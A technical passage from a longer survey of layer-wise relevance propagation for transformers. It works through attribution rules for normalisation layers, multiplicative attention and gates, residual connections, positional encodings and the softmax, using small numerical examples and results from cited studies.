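| Outputs of LayerNorm | 4, 1, −2, −1 | 2 |
| Inputs, Gradient×Input | 4.5, −4.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |
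| Inputs, divisor held constant | 6, −3, 0, −1 | 2 |
| Inputs, whole layer as identity | 4, 1, −2, −1 | 2 |

A token's relevance is the sum over the entries of its vector, so under Gradient×Input this token would receive a score of zero.

Ali and colleagues repair LayerNorm by treating √(Var + ε) as a constant. The layer then subtracts the mean, which is a linear map, and multiplies by a fixed number. The basic rule applies to both steps and conserves total relevance. For the division, it reduces to an identity rule, so each centred entry receives exactly the relevance of its normalised version. The learned scale doesn't change the split, but the learned shift acts as a bias and absorbs some relevance.

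Some implementations apply the identity rule to the whole normalization layer, including the subtraction of the mean. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) does this when applying LRP to a transformer model of the atmosphere. This approach gives the token the same total relevance but distributes it differently among the token's entries, which can cause problems at residual connections.

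Achtibat and colleagues later derived the identity rule for the division from deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the function around the zero vector, where each output has a nonzero derivative only with respect to its own input, x_j. That derivative is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. For an entry of 1 in a vector with standard deviation 1, the linear term is then 316 and the remainder is −315. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to x_j as well, so x_j receives all the relevance. The expansion explains why no other entry receives any, but its linear term is a very poor approximation, so the amount x_j receives follows from the decision to conserve relevance.

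RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides each entry by the root mean square of the vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The same derivation applies, with the mean square in place of the variance, so Gradient×Input again loses almost all the relevance. If the divisor is held constant, each output depends on only one input, so the identity rule applies to the whole layer apart from any bias.

Holding the divisor constant ignores the fact that a large entry shrinks all the others. *Playing the Network Backward* describes LayerNorm as coupling the features of a token through its mean and variance. In RMSNorm, the vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so the first output is 0.2. If we set the second entry to zero, the first output rises to 1.41, about seven times as much. The identity rule nevertheless gives the second entry no share in the first output's relevance. The repair restores the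 total relevance, but the attribution then describes a model whose divisors never change.

A missing normalisation rule is easy to overlook because the heatmap can still highlight the right object. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Achtibat and colleagues to five image transformers, using ordinary gradients for the layers that had no published rules. The relevance at the input summed to zero on four models and to 3.08 times the class score on the fifth. Yet on those four models, the pixel with the highest relevance lay inside the labelled object for 80% to 93% of the 100 test images. With HiLRP's own rules, the sums ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score, so those rules avoid the collapse to zero but do not conserve relevance exactly at the pixels.

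The same team found that this repair doesn't work for the normalisation layer in MobileViT-v2, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. That layer subtracts a mean taken over the whole image, which makes every location depend on every other. Treating the mean as a constant made the heatmaps less accurate at locating objects and didn't improve conservation.

### Products of two computed signals

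Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and the model computes all of these from the input. Suppose y = ab with a = 3 and b = 4, and y has a relevance of 12. The ε-rule with a negligible ε gives all 12 to a if we treat b as a fixed weight, and all 12 to b if we treat a as the fixed weight. Applying the rule to both factors therefore assigns a total of 24 instead of 12. Gradient×Input also assigns 24, because a·∂y/∂a and b·∂y/∂b both equal ab.

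Achtibat and colleagues prove that the ε-rule also double-counts relevance in matrix products. For O = AV, it gives the attention weights A a total equal to the relevance of O, apart from the small amount that ε absorbs, and gives the values V the same total. The z+-rule also double-counts. They report that two early adaptations of LRP to attention had this problem, and that a third removed the excess only by rescaling the relevance afterwards.

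Two rules repair this, and Arras and colleagues trace both to earlier work on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks in which a computed number, the gate, multiplies a signal to control how much of it the network keeps. The signal-take-all rule gives all the relevance to the signal, so in the example a receives 12 if b is the gate. The uniform rule splits the relevance equally, so each factor receives 6.

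Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They set missing factors to zero. If a comes first, it contributes nothing because the product is still zero, and b then contributes 12. In the opposite order, b contributes nothing and a contributes 12, so each factor's average is 6. By the same reasoning, each factor in a product of N factors receives 1/N of the total.

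The Shapley values depend on the value that replaces a missing factor. If b is a gate and its baseline is 1, which leaves the signal unchanged, a receives 7.5 and b receives 4.5. If both baselines are zero, the factors' sizes do not affect the split, so 0.01 and 1200 would each receive half the relevance of their product. The equal split is a reasonable default when neither factor is clearly the gate, as with queries and keys. For an attention weight and a value, both repairs are defensible. Signal-take-all credits the information that a token supplied, whereas the equal split also credits the choice to attend to that token.

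The choice between signal-take-all and an equal split affects which tokens receive relevance, because the query, keys and values can come from different tokens. CP-LRP (Ali et al.) uses signal-take-all: it treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) uses the equal split, so it must also propagate relevance back through the softmax.

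### Smooth activations and gated units

Many transformers replace the ReLU with a smooth function. GELU computes z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU computes z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both resemble a ReLU for large inputs, but they dip slightly below zero for moderately negative ones.

Neither function scales in proportion to its input, so Gradient×Input doesn't conserve relevance. At a GELU with input z, Gradient×Input multiplies the relevance by 1 + zφ(z)/Φ(z), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor is 1.01 at z = 3, 1.29 at z = 1 and −0.53 at z = −1. The curve slopes downward at z = −1, so a neuron with positive relevance passes down negative relevance.

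The identity rule passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, since the function has one input and one output and there is nothing to divide. This is equivalent to treating Φ(z) or σ(z) as a constant gate on z, which makes the rule another case of signal-take-all. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations of LRP for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, had no rule for the activations in feed-forward layers. Results from those implementations therefore don't fully represent the current rules.

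The identity rule is only safe for functions that return zero when their input is zero. If a neuron's value is zero but it receives relevance, the next rule applied has to divide by zero or by a tiny stabilising constant, and the scores become extremely large. GELU and SiLU meet this condition, but a sigmoid doesn't, because it returns 0.5 for an input of zero. The softmax has a similar problem, since logits of zero still produce positive attention weights.

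Gated feed-forward layers combine an activation with a product. In Llama 2, the layer applies two linear maps to a token's vector and multiplies the results entry by entry, after passing one of them through SiLU:

h = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

A gated feed-forward layer multiplies SiLU(W₁x) by W₂x elementwise, and a third linear map then produces the output. Without a rule for the product, this layer doubles the relevance. Ali and colleagues didn't discuss such layers. When Achtibat and colleagues tested CP-LRP on them, they extended its logic by treating SiLU(W₁x) as a constant and sending all the relevance through W₂x. Their own method sends half the relevance through each factor.

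Here both factors come from the same token. If the linear maps have no biases, both repairs give the token the same total relevance at this layer. They differ only in how they distribute it over the token's entries, which matters because the layers below process the entries differently. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP rules throughout a model and then replaced them one layer type at a time. Faithfulness improved with each replacement, including the one in the gated layers.

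*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines the two repairs in one model. It treats attention weights as constants and splits relevance equally in multiplicative gates, then uses the resulting rules to estimate how much each internal component of a language model affects the model's output.

### Residual connections

Write x for the input of a block and F for the block's result. For each entry, the residual connection is a linear layer with these two inputs and weights of 1, so the basic rule splits the relevance R of the sum by contribution:

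R(x) = x/(x + F) · R and R(F) = F/(x + F) · R

If the skip path carries x = 3 and the block outputs F = 1, the skip path receives three quarters of the relevance and the block receives one quarter. Gradient×Input produces the same split without division, so Nishankar and colleagues use ordinary automatic differentiation for residual additions.

As in any linear layer, the relevance shares at a residual addition become very large when the two contributions, x and F, nearly cancel. With x = 3 and F = −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 30 and −29. The ε-rule with ε = 0.1 halves both scores but absorbs half of the relevance. A model with 16 blocks, such as Llama-3.2-1B, has 32 residual additions where this can happen.

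Large opposite scores can be correct, because the branches may really have strong opposing effects. Suppose the derivative of the output score with respect to the sum is 2. Gradient×Input then gives the sum a relevance of only 0.2, which splits into 6 and −5.8. If the layers above are linear, removing one branch would lower the output score by 6, and removing the other would raise it by 5.8.

The scores are misleading if a rule higher up has assigned a near-zero entry more relevance than its value justifies, which can happen when the whole of LayerNorm is treated as an identity. Suppose the token's vector has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so LayerNorm turns the entry of 0.1 into −1.9. If the derivative with respect to that output is 2, the output's relevance is −3.8. The identity rule passes all of it to the entry of 0.1, and the residual connection then splits it into −114 and 110.2.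 If the mean subtraction is instead treated as a linear map, and the derivatives average to zero over the token's entries, the entry's relevance is 0.2 and the branches receive 6 and −5.8, as before. This is a strong reason to apply the identity rule only to the division.

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* uses the identity rule for the whole layer but avoids this explosion by splitting relevance equally at skip connections. The scores stay small, but a branch that added nothing to the sum still receives half the relevance. The shares also depend on how many branches the designer chose rather than on what each branch computed. Splitting by contribution is the better default, but it needs a check for sums close to zero.

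### Positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need positional encodings. A model with learned encodings adds a trained vector P_i for position i to the token's embedding E_i before the first block. Rotary encodings, which Llama models use, instead rotate each query and key in every attention layer by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens.

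Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods discard the relevance that belongs to position. For learned encodings, the argument is simple. The first block receives z_i = E_i + P_i, and the rule for a sum gives the positional part of each entry

R(P_i) = P_i/(E_i + P_i + ε) · R(z_i)

An attribution that reports only the relevance of E_i drops the positional relevance, so its scores no longer add up to the total. In DeiT, a family of image transformers, the positional share was 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. The same rule applies to sinusoidal encodings, which use fixed sine and cosine values instead of trained vectors. Users who need only one score per token can avoid the loss by reporting the relevance of the sum z_i, but this doesn't separate a word's meaning from its position in the sentence.

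The argument for rotary encodings is weaker. The rotation matrix depends only on position, so ordinary LRP treats it as fixed weights and passes all the relevance to the query or key. Nishankar and colleagues classify the rotation as a linear map for this reason. Bakish and colleagues instead count the rotation matrix as an input and apply the equal split for products. In each layer, the positional relevance of token i is then half the relevance of its rotated query plus half that of its rotated key. They store this amount separately for each layer, and a token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its embedding relevance and of its positional relevance from all layers.

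This rule assigns relevance to the rotation without measuring how much the rotation changed the result. A token at position zero has a rotation angle of zero, so its query and key stay the same, yet the rotation still receives half the relevance. The relevance attributed to position is really a share of the relevance of queries and keys. The rule also requires a method that sends relevance to queries and keys, so it can't work with CP-LRP.

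Bakish and colleagues also give a small example in which existing rules assign zero to both tokens even though, they argue, the output depends on position. The model uses ALiBi, an encoding that changes the attention logits according to the distance between tokens, and all its value vectors equal a constant b. But the calculation leaves out the softmax. With it, the attention weights sum to one and the output is b regardless of position, so zero attribution would be correct.

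Their measurements are more persuasive. They restored a text's tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the model's squared error, where lower is better. The film-review models were fine-tuned classifiers, while LLaMA 3 was not fine-tuned for its tasks.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positional relevance only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
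| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next token | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The combined method reduced the error by 14.5% for LLaMA 2-7B and by about 3% for next-token prediction. Bakish and colleagues report a gain of 51.41% for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the result for positional relevance alone, and the combined method gained 39%. When they removed tokens instead of restoring them, the combined method had a slightly higher error on Tiny-LLaMA than AttnLRP (4.08 compared with 4.03).

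One test on DeiT masked the least relevant parts of each image first and measured how well the model's accuracy held up. The combined method improved this score by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. When the most relevant parts were masked first, the combined method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

The combined scores often rank tokens better, but these gains don't show that position is the reason. All the language models in the table use rotary encodings, so their positional scores consist of query and key relevance collected from every layer. These scores could rank tokens well even if word order hardly mattered. The way the method pools scores also matters, since the combined method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures when Bakish and colleagues removed the separate storage for each layer on LLaMA 2-7B. A fairer test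 would pool the query and key relevance in the same way without labelling any of it positional.

The final scores don't conserve relevance. Bakish and colleagues prove conservation for rotary encodings assuming that the underlying method conserves relevance, but AttnLRP lets the softmax absorb some of it. Keeping only the positive parts then changes the total again and removes all evidence against the output. Including the relevance assigned to position corrects an omission in models with learned encodings, but in models with rotary encodings the extra scores are better treated as an optional way to rank tokens.

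## Why the softmax resists a faithful backward rule

AttnLRP splits the relevance of O = AV equally between the attention weights A and the values V, then must divide each weight's share among the logits that produced it. Researchers have found workable rules for normalisation layers and products, but each rule they have tried for the softmax fails in some ordinary case.

The failures appear even in a small attention head. Suppose a single query attends to three tokens with attention logits (2, 1, 0), and the tokens have scalar values 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns the logits into the weights (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), so the head's output is 0.665 − 0.090 = 0.575. We take this output as the score to explain. We calculate the figures for this head and its variants from the definitions, not from an experiment.

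### The derivative and the rule it gives

Write x_i for the logit of token i, A_i for its weight, v_i for its value and o for the output. The softmax is

A_j = exp(x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_k)

Raising x_i increases the denominator of every weight but the numerator of only one, so the derivatives take two forms:

∂A_i/∂x_i = A_i(1 − A_i), and ∂A_j/∂x_i = −A_i A_j for j ≠ i

The derivatives of the three attention weights with respect to the first logit are 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060. They sum to zero because the weights always sum to one, so a token can gain attention only if other tokens lose it.

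Gradient×Input turns these derivatives into a propagation rule. In the formula R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂A_j/∂x_i)(x_i/A_j) R(A_j), the factor A_j cancels, which leaves

R(x_i) = x_i (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_j R(A_j))

AttnLRP uses this rule, which Achtibat and colleagues derive from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual logits. Arras and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to Gradient×Input for the softmax layer alone. The bracket is the difference between the relevance of weight i and the relevance it would have if the weights shared their total relevance in proportion to their size.

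In the worked head, the equal split gives the weights relevance of (0.333, 0, −0.045), half of each product A_i v_i, for a total of 0.288. The first logit receives 2 × (0.333 − 0.665 × 0.288) = 0.283, the second −0.070 and the third 0. These add up to 0.212, so 0.075 of the weights' relevance reaches no logit.

Without the equal split, Gradient×Input assigns this head too much relevance instead of too little. Ali and colleagues proved how large the error is. For one query, the total that reaches the values, the keys and the query is

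R(o) + 2 · Cov(x, v) · ∂f/∂o

The covariance is taken over the tokens, with the attention weights as probabilities. In the worked head it is 0.424. Gradient×Input therefore assigns 0.575 through the values and 0.424 through each of the keys and the query, a total of 1.424, about 2.5 times the output. If the tokens with high logits had low values, the covariance would be negative and the total would be smaller than the output.

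Ali and colleagues simplify the equation for this result by assuming that a head's logits and token vectors both have a weighted mean of zero. Training does not enforce this assumption, but the result holds without it. Their general equation has one extra term for the keys, E[x(v − E[v])], and one for the query, E[(x − E[x])v]. Both equal the covariance whatever the means are.

### Removing a token moves its weight to the others

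Suppose we mask token k so that its weight becomes zero. The softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − A_k to make them sum to one again, and the output falls by

A_k(v_k − o) / (1 − A_k)

You et al. mask tokens in this way across a whole model to compute leave-one-out scores for text. The table compares the result for the single head with two simpler quantities.

| Token | Weight × value | Derivative of the output with respect to the logit | Fall in output when the token is removed |
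|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.283 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.141 | −0.186 |
| 3 | −0.090 | −0.142 | −0.156 |
| Sum | 0.575 | 0 | 0.502 |

Token 2 has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the output directly. But removing it raises the output by 0.186, because most of its weight moves to token 1. Removing token 1 lowers the output by more than its weight times its value, because it also puts more weight on token 3, which pulls the output down.

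The fall in output also equals A_k(v_k − m_k), where m_k is the head's output without token k. Weight times value is therefore correct only if the remaining tokens would produce an output of zero. Adding 1 to every value changes the first column to (1.330, 0.245, 0) but leaves the last column unchanged. Zero has no special meaning as a value in attention, because the head always replaces a missing value with an average of the others.

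The derivative, A_k(v_k − o), does take the other tokens into account. It equals the effect of removing token k multiplied by 1 − A_k. The two nearly agree when the token's weight is 0.01, but when the weight is 0.99, the derivative is only a hundredth of the removal effect.

Dividing the derivative by 1 − A_k would give the exact effect of removing each token from a single head, with almost no extra computation. However, the effects sum to 0.502 rather than 0.575, so they don't decompose the output. They can also be misleading when several tokens carry the same information.

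*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with attention weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), which give an output of 1. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because the other takes over its weight. Removing both shifts all the attention to the third token and lowers the output to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each of the two important tokens a score of 0, while weight times value gives each 0.5.

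They call this effect attention self-repair and prove that it also makes the gradient vanish. Let g_k be the derivative of the model's output score with respect to weight k. The derivative with respect to logit j is then

A_j Σ_k A_k(g_j − g_k)

If g is the same for all tokens with substantial weights, the differences between their g values are zero, and the remaining terms are small because the other tokens have small weights. Raising A_j also lowers the weights of similar tokens, and the two effects cancel, even when the model depends heavily on the information these tokens share.

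Edin and colleagues searched language models for self-repair to find out how common it is. They took the 1% of attention weights with the largest product A_j g_j and kept the cases in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the standard deviation of g across those tokens was less than a tenth of its mean. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1200 depending on the model and dataset. The search shows that self-repair is frequent, but the counts depend on thresholds that the team chose to get examples to plot, and they don't measure how much of an attribution self-repair distorts.

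Leave-one-out scores are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a softmax rule. Edin and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the causal question. If a change to the input would affect several attention logits together, their joint effect matters; otherwise, their individual effects matter.

### Zero logits still produce attention

When all N logits are zero, the softmax still outputs a weight of 1/N for each. Achtibat and colleagues compare this nonzero output to a bias and conclude that some of the relevance should not be assigned to any input.

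The linear terms of the Taylor expansion do not add up to the attention weight. For the first weight in the worked head, they are 0.445 from the first logit, −0.163 from the second and 0 from the third. Their sum is 0.283, which leaves a remainder of 0.383 from the weight of 0.665. Of that remainder, 0.333 is the weight the softmax would give if all the logits were zero, and the other 0.049 is the error of the linear approximation. For the third weight, the linear terms sum to −0.142, and the remainder of 0.232 consists of the same 0.333 and an error of −0.101.

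The derivatives of the attention weights with respect to any one logit sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel when added across the weights, and the remainders always add up to one. The linear terms can therefore explain why one token gets more attention than another, but not why the total attention is nonzero.

Letting the remainder absorb relevance is well justified when all the logits are zero, because no match between query and key has then influenced the attention. It is less justified for the approximation error, because the logits did cause that part of the weight and the rule fails to assign it to them. The rule can't separate this error from the weight that would be present if all the logits were zero.

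The amount lost can be large. In an ablation on image transformers, Nishankar and colleagues found that propagating through the softmax kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when they held the attention weights constant. They therefore regard the softmax version as a heuristic that sharpens contrast, not a decomposition of the class score. On one of their models, ViT-B, the softmax version located objects better, although its conservation error was more than twice as large. Whether 0.29 counts as a failure depends partly on whether relevance assigned to a bias is considered preserved.

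You et al. raise a different objection, which concerns how LRP handles zero or uniform logits. They argue that uniform attention is default behaviour and that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, although leave-one-out scores would be near zero if all the features were near zero. This objection applies to rules that share the remainder among the logits, but not to the AttnLRP softmax rule, which multiplies by x_i and so assigns no relevance to a logit of zero.

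### Adding the same number to every logit

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels, so the weights and the output stay the same. The logit scores still change, because the rule multiplies each shifted logit by an unchanged derivative.

| Added to every logit | Logits | Logit scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0.070, 0.142 | 0.212 |
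| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.283, −0.070, 0 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 12, 11, 10 | 1.696, −0.774, −0.709 | 0.212 |

In the first row, the token with the most attention gets zero relevance, and the two tokens that lower the output get positive relevance. The last row has the expected signs, but all three scores are larger in magnitude than the output of 0.575, and the first is almost three times as large. Every row has the same total, so a conservation test can't tell the rows apart.

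The underlying problem is that zero is an arbitrary reference for a logit. A token has no influence on the head when its logit is minus infinity, while a logit of zero can mean strong or weak attention depending on the other logits. Software often subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, to avoid numbers too large to store. This doesn't affect the weights, but in the worked head it produces the logits in the first row. Applying the rule after the subtraction would give different scores from applying it before.

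Measuring every logit from a fixed reference, such as their weighted mean, would remove the dependence on c. But the choice of reference would also be arbitrary, and using the weighted mean, the largest logit or the smallest logit would give different scores.

The problem is easier to see in a head whose logits are all equal. With the same values (1, 0, −1), the output is 0 whether every logit is 0 or 10, and removing the first token lowers it by 0.5 in both cases. But the rule gives the first logit a score of 0 when the logits are 0 and 1.67 when they are 10. You et al. identify large, similar logits as a case where the linear approximation fails. In this head, when the logits are 10, the approximation ranks the tokens correctly but overstates their effects.

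Whether the shift changes the tokens' relevance depends on its source. Many models compute a key as k_i = W_K t_i + b, where t_i is the token's vector and b is a bias. The dot product of the query with b is the same for every token, so the bias adds a constant to all the logits. In the backward pass, the rule for linear layers assigns the corresponding part of each key's relevance to the bias, so that part doesn't reach the tokens. The query's relevance doesn't change either, because it is summed over all the logits and the extra parts cancel. The tokens therefore receive the same scores as they would without the bias. Rotary encodings are an exception because they rotate the bias by a different angle at each position, which makes its contribution to the logits vary between tokens.

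There is no such protection if the shift comes from a component that all token vectors share. Suppose each vector is t_i = u + e_i, where the e_i alone would produce the logits (2, 1, 0) and the shared part u adds 10 to each. Because u is part of the tokens, the linear rule assigns its relevance to them. If the query and keys each take half of the relevance of the logits, the tokens receive (0.848, −0.387, −0.355) through their keys, instead of the (0.141, −0.035, 0) they would receive without u. Most of the size of these scores therefore comes from u, even though removing u from every key would not change the attention pattern.

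This again violates implementation invariance, since two heads with the same attention weights and output can give their tokens different scores. It is also a reason to distrust the size of query and key relevance, even in a correct implementation.

A related problem can occur at the output of a classifier. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how to alter a convolutional network by adding the same amount t to all its class scores, where t depends strongly on the features in one corner of the last pooling layer. The class probabilities and the heatmaps that explain them don't change, but heatmaps that explain a pre-softmax score become strongly distorted. The paper demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, but the argument extends to LRP. Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids the problem, because t cancels.

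### Saturated attention has almost no gradient

When one token receives nearly all the attention, small changes to its logit barely affect the weights. With logits of (10, 0, 0) and values of (1, 0, 0), the first weight and the output are both 0.9999. The derivative A₁(1 − A₁) is about 0.00009, and multiplying it by 10 and by the half share gives the first logit a score of about 0.0005. But setting this logit to 0 would make the weights equal and cut the output to 1/3.

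The same flatness makes tokens that receive almost no attention easy to miss. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a token with a small weight α gets a large weight only after its logit rises by about log(1/α), and a first-order estimate can't capture that increase in weight. In this head, each of the other two tokens has a weight of 0.000045, so its logit would have to rise by about 10.

The first token still receives relevance under AttnLRP, because the other half of the output's relevance goes to its value, but the explanation of why the head attended to it almost disappears. AttnLRP therefore gives the least information about the query and keys for the heads that focus most sharply on one token. Achtibat and colleagues warn that a softmax at the output of a classifier has no value path to carry the relevance. If a probability is close to 1 and only that probability has relevance,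 the rule returns R(x_i) ≈ x_i(R − 1 · R) = 0. They suggest explaining a probability with a higher temperature, which means dividing all the logits by a number above 1 before the softmax, but they did not test this.

Edin and colleagues compute the forward pass as usual, then recalculate the attention softmax with the temperature raised to 2 to obtain the gradients. In the saturated example, this lowers the first weight to 0.987 and raises A₁(1 − A₁) from 0.00009 to 0.013. The higher temperature also helps with self-repair, because more tokens have weights large enough to matter and their values are less likely to be the same. However, the gradients are those of an attention pattern the model didn't use.

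Their own ablation suggests that the temperature adjustment helps modestly. They measured comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens changes the prediction more. Without the temperature adjustment, comprehensiveness fell in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, rose in 9 and stayed the same to two decimals in 4. Removing their correction for normalisation layers often lowered it far more. On one model and dataset, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without that correction, but only to 0.68 without the temperature adjustment.

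A more direct solution is to stop approximating the softmax as linear. *AtP* (2024) improves attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an internal activation by a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. The original method can miss important queries and keys when attention is saturated. The improved version recomputes the softmax with the new query or key, then multiplies the exact change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights.

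For the saturated head, this gives the correct fall of 0.667 when the first logit becomes 0. It works for any single head whose output is the score, because that output is linear in the attention weights. However, the results don't decompose the output. In the original head with logits (2, 1, 0), setting each logit to 0 separately lowers the output by 0.575, −0.105 and 0, which sum to 0.470, but setting all three to 0 at once lowers it by 0.575. The method also needs extra attention computations, whereas LRP needs only one backward pass.

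*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the error in attribution patching comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than from the nonlinearity at the changed component. If so, treating one softmax exactly would correct only a small part of the error. The two findings are compatible, though, because the rest of the network contains other softmax layers that can also be saturated. The experiments tested attribution patching rather than LRP, and changed single tokens in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

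*Whose Effect Is It?* also measures how much influence passes through the softmax. When its authors replaced a model's whole internal state at one point with that from another input, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect, so most of the influence didn't pass through the softmax. But when they replaced only a part of the state that they had trained to produce a certain effect, much of the unintended influence did pass through the attention weights. The softmax may therefore matter much more for some questions about a model than for others.

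### Forcing the relevance to add up

Several earlier methods required the softmax to conserve relevance exactly. The table shows the results of different ways of handling the remainder in the worked head, where the weights have a total relevance of 0.288.

| Treatment of the remainder | Scores of the three logits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Identity rule: each logit takes its own weight's relevance | 0.333, 0, −0.045 | 0.288 |
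| Share the remainder equally among the logits | 0.308, −0.045, 0.025 | 0.288 |
| Leave it out and rescale the linear terms | 0.486, −0.199, 0 | 0.288 |
| Let it absorb relevance (AttnLRP) | 0.283, −0.070, 0 | 0.212 |
| Absorb it and keep only positive linear terms | 0.179, 0, 0 | 0.179 |

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the identity rule to Chefer and colleagues (2021) and, less certainly, to Ding and colleagues (2017), who skipped activation functions without discussing the softmax. The rule ignores the competition between tokens because it gives the second logit no relevance, even though raising that logit would reduce the attention on the first token.

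Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, shared the remainder among the logits. They wanted to measure what proportion of each prediction came from the source sentence and what proportion from the words already translated, so they needed positive scores with a fixed total. Their rule divides the softmax output at zero, 1/N, equally among the N logits, adds each logit's linear term, and distributes relevance in proportion to the positive results.

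For the first weight in the worked head, each logit starts with 1/9. Adding the linear terms gives 0.556, −0.052 and 0.111. Dropping the negative result leaves the first logit with 83% of the weight's relevance and the third with 17%, even though the third logit is 0.

If a logit of zero is given relevance, the ε-rule divides by almost zero when it passes that relevance on to the query and key, as it does for a sigmoid. Suppose the third logit is 0 because two products of query and key entries, 1 and −1, cancel. The identity rule gives this logit a relevance of −0.045, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the two products receive about −45,000 and 45,000. The AttnLRP rule avoids this because its scores contain the logit x_i as a factor, so the relevance approaches zero along with the logit and their ratio stays finite.

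Logits this close to zero may not be rare, because an attention head in a language model computes about 131,000 logits for a 512-token input, and each layer has many heads. Achtibat and colleagues tested the effect on LLaMA 2-7B, using a passage about Mount Everest and a question about the height climbers reached in 1922. When they absorbed the remainder or treated the attention weights as constants, the token scores lay between −4 and 4. When they used the identity rule or shared the remainder equally, the scores ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

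That comparison is good evidence against combining either of these softmax rules with the ε-rule, but it doesn't fully reproduce the earlier methods, because Achtibat and colleagues changed only the softmax rule and kept their own rules elsewhere. Voita and colleagues used positive contributions throughout, which makes an explosion less likely. In the example with products of 1 and −1, their denominator would be 1 instead of 0. Achtibat and colleagues also left the complete methods of Voita and Chefer out of their benchmark because of instabilities in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. Arras and colleagues left them out too, partly because of that report, so the two exclusions are not independent evidence.

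Leaving out the remainder avoids giving relevance to zero logits but can reverse signs. The linear terms of the third weight sum to −0.142, although the weight is positive. Dividing by this negative sum makes the first logit's negative influence on the third weight count as positive. The third token lowers the output, so the first logit should gain relevance for reducing that token's weight, but it loses 0.038 instead. If the linear terms cancel, the denominator is zero and the scores can explode again.

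The last treatment in the table applies the z+-rule to the linear terms and the remainder. Achtibat and colleagues propose it as an option for image transformers, whose attributions tend to be noisy. It takes more computation than the usual softmax rule, and in the worked head it discards the effect of the second logit. If speed matters, they recommend bypassing the softmax, because doing so made little difference to faithfulness in the standard image transformers they tested.

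## Treating attention weights as constants

The simplest way to avoid the failures of softmax rules is to send no relevance into the softmax. CP-LRP does this by holding each attention weight at the value it had in the forward pass.

### The rule

Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output O = AV is a linear layer whose weights are A and whose inputs are the values. Ali and colleagues therefore apply the basic rule for linear layers. If A_ji is the weight that position j gives to token i, and p indexes the entries of a vector, the rule is

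R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / O_jp) · R(O_jp)

The sum over j collects relevance from every position that attended to token i. The relevance then passes through the value matrix to the token's vector, again by the linear rule. The attention weights, logits, queries and keys all receive zero relevance.

In the three-token head with weights (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and values (1, 0, −1), the tokens receive relevance scores of 0.665, 0 and −0.090, which add up to the output of 0.575. Adding a bias of 1 to the values raises the output to 1.575. Because the weights sum to one, the bias contributes 1 whatever the attention pattern. It therefore absorbs a relevance of 1, and the tokens keep their scores.

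### What the attribution explains

CP-LRP explains the output given where the model attended, but not why it attended there. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026), which presents an attribution method for image transformers, makes this distinction precise by writing a layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where B is a bias and L(X) is a linear map computed from the input X. For attention, L(X) consists of the attention weights together with the fixed value and output matrices. By the product rule, the derivative of F is L(X) plus a term for how L(X) changes with X. In an attention layer, this second term comes entirely through the queries and keys, and CP-LRP drops it.

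For a single head, a token's CP-LRP score is therefore exactly how far the output would fall if the token's value became zero and every attention weight stayed the same. In the worked head, the first token's score is 0.665, whereas masking that token lowers the output by 0.844.

### The case for constant weights

The messages from each output entry sum to that entry's relevance, so conservation is exact apart from biases and any stabilising ε. The softmax leaves no remainder that absorbs relevance or has to be redistributed. For this reason, Nishankar and colleagues made CP-LRP the default in HiLRP.

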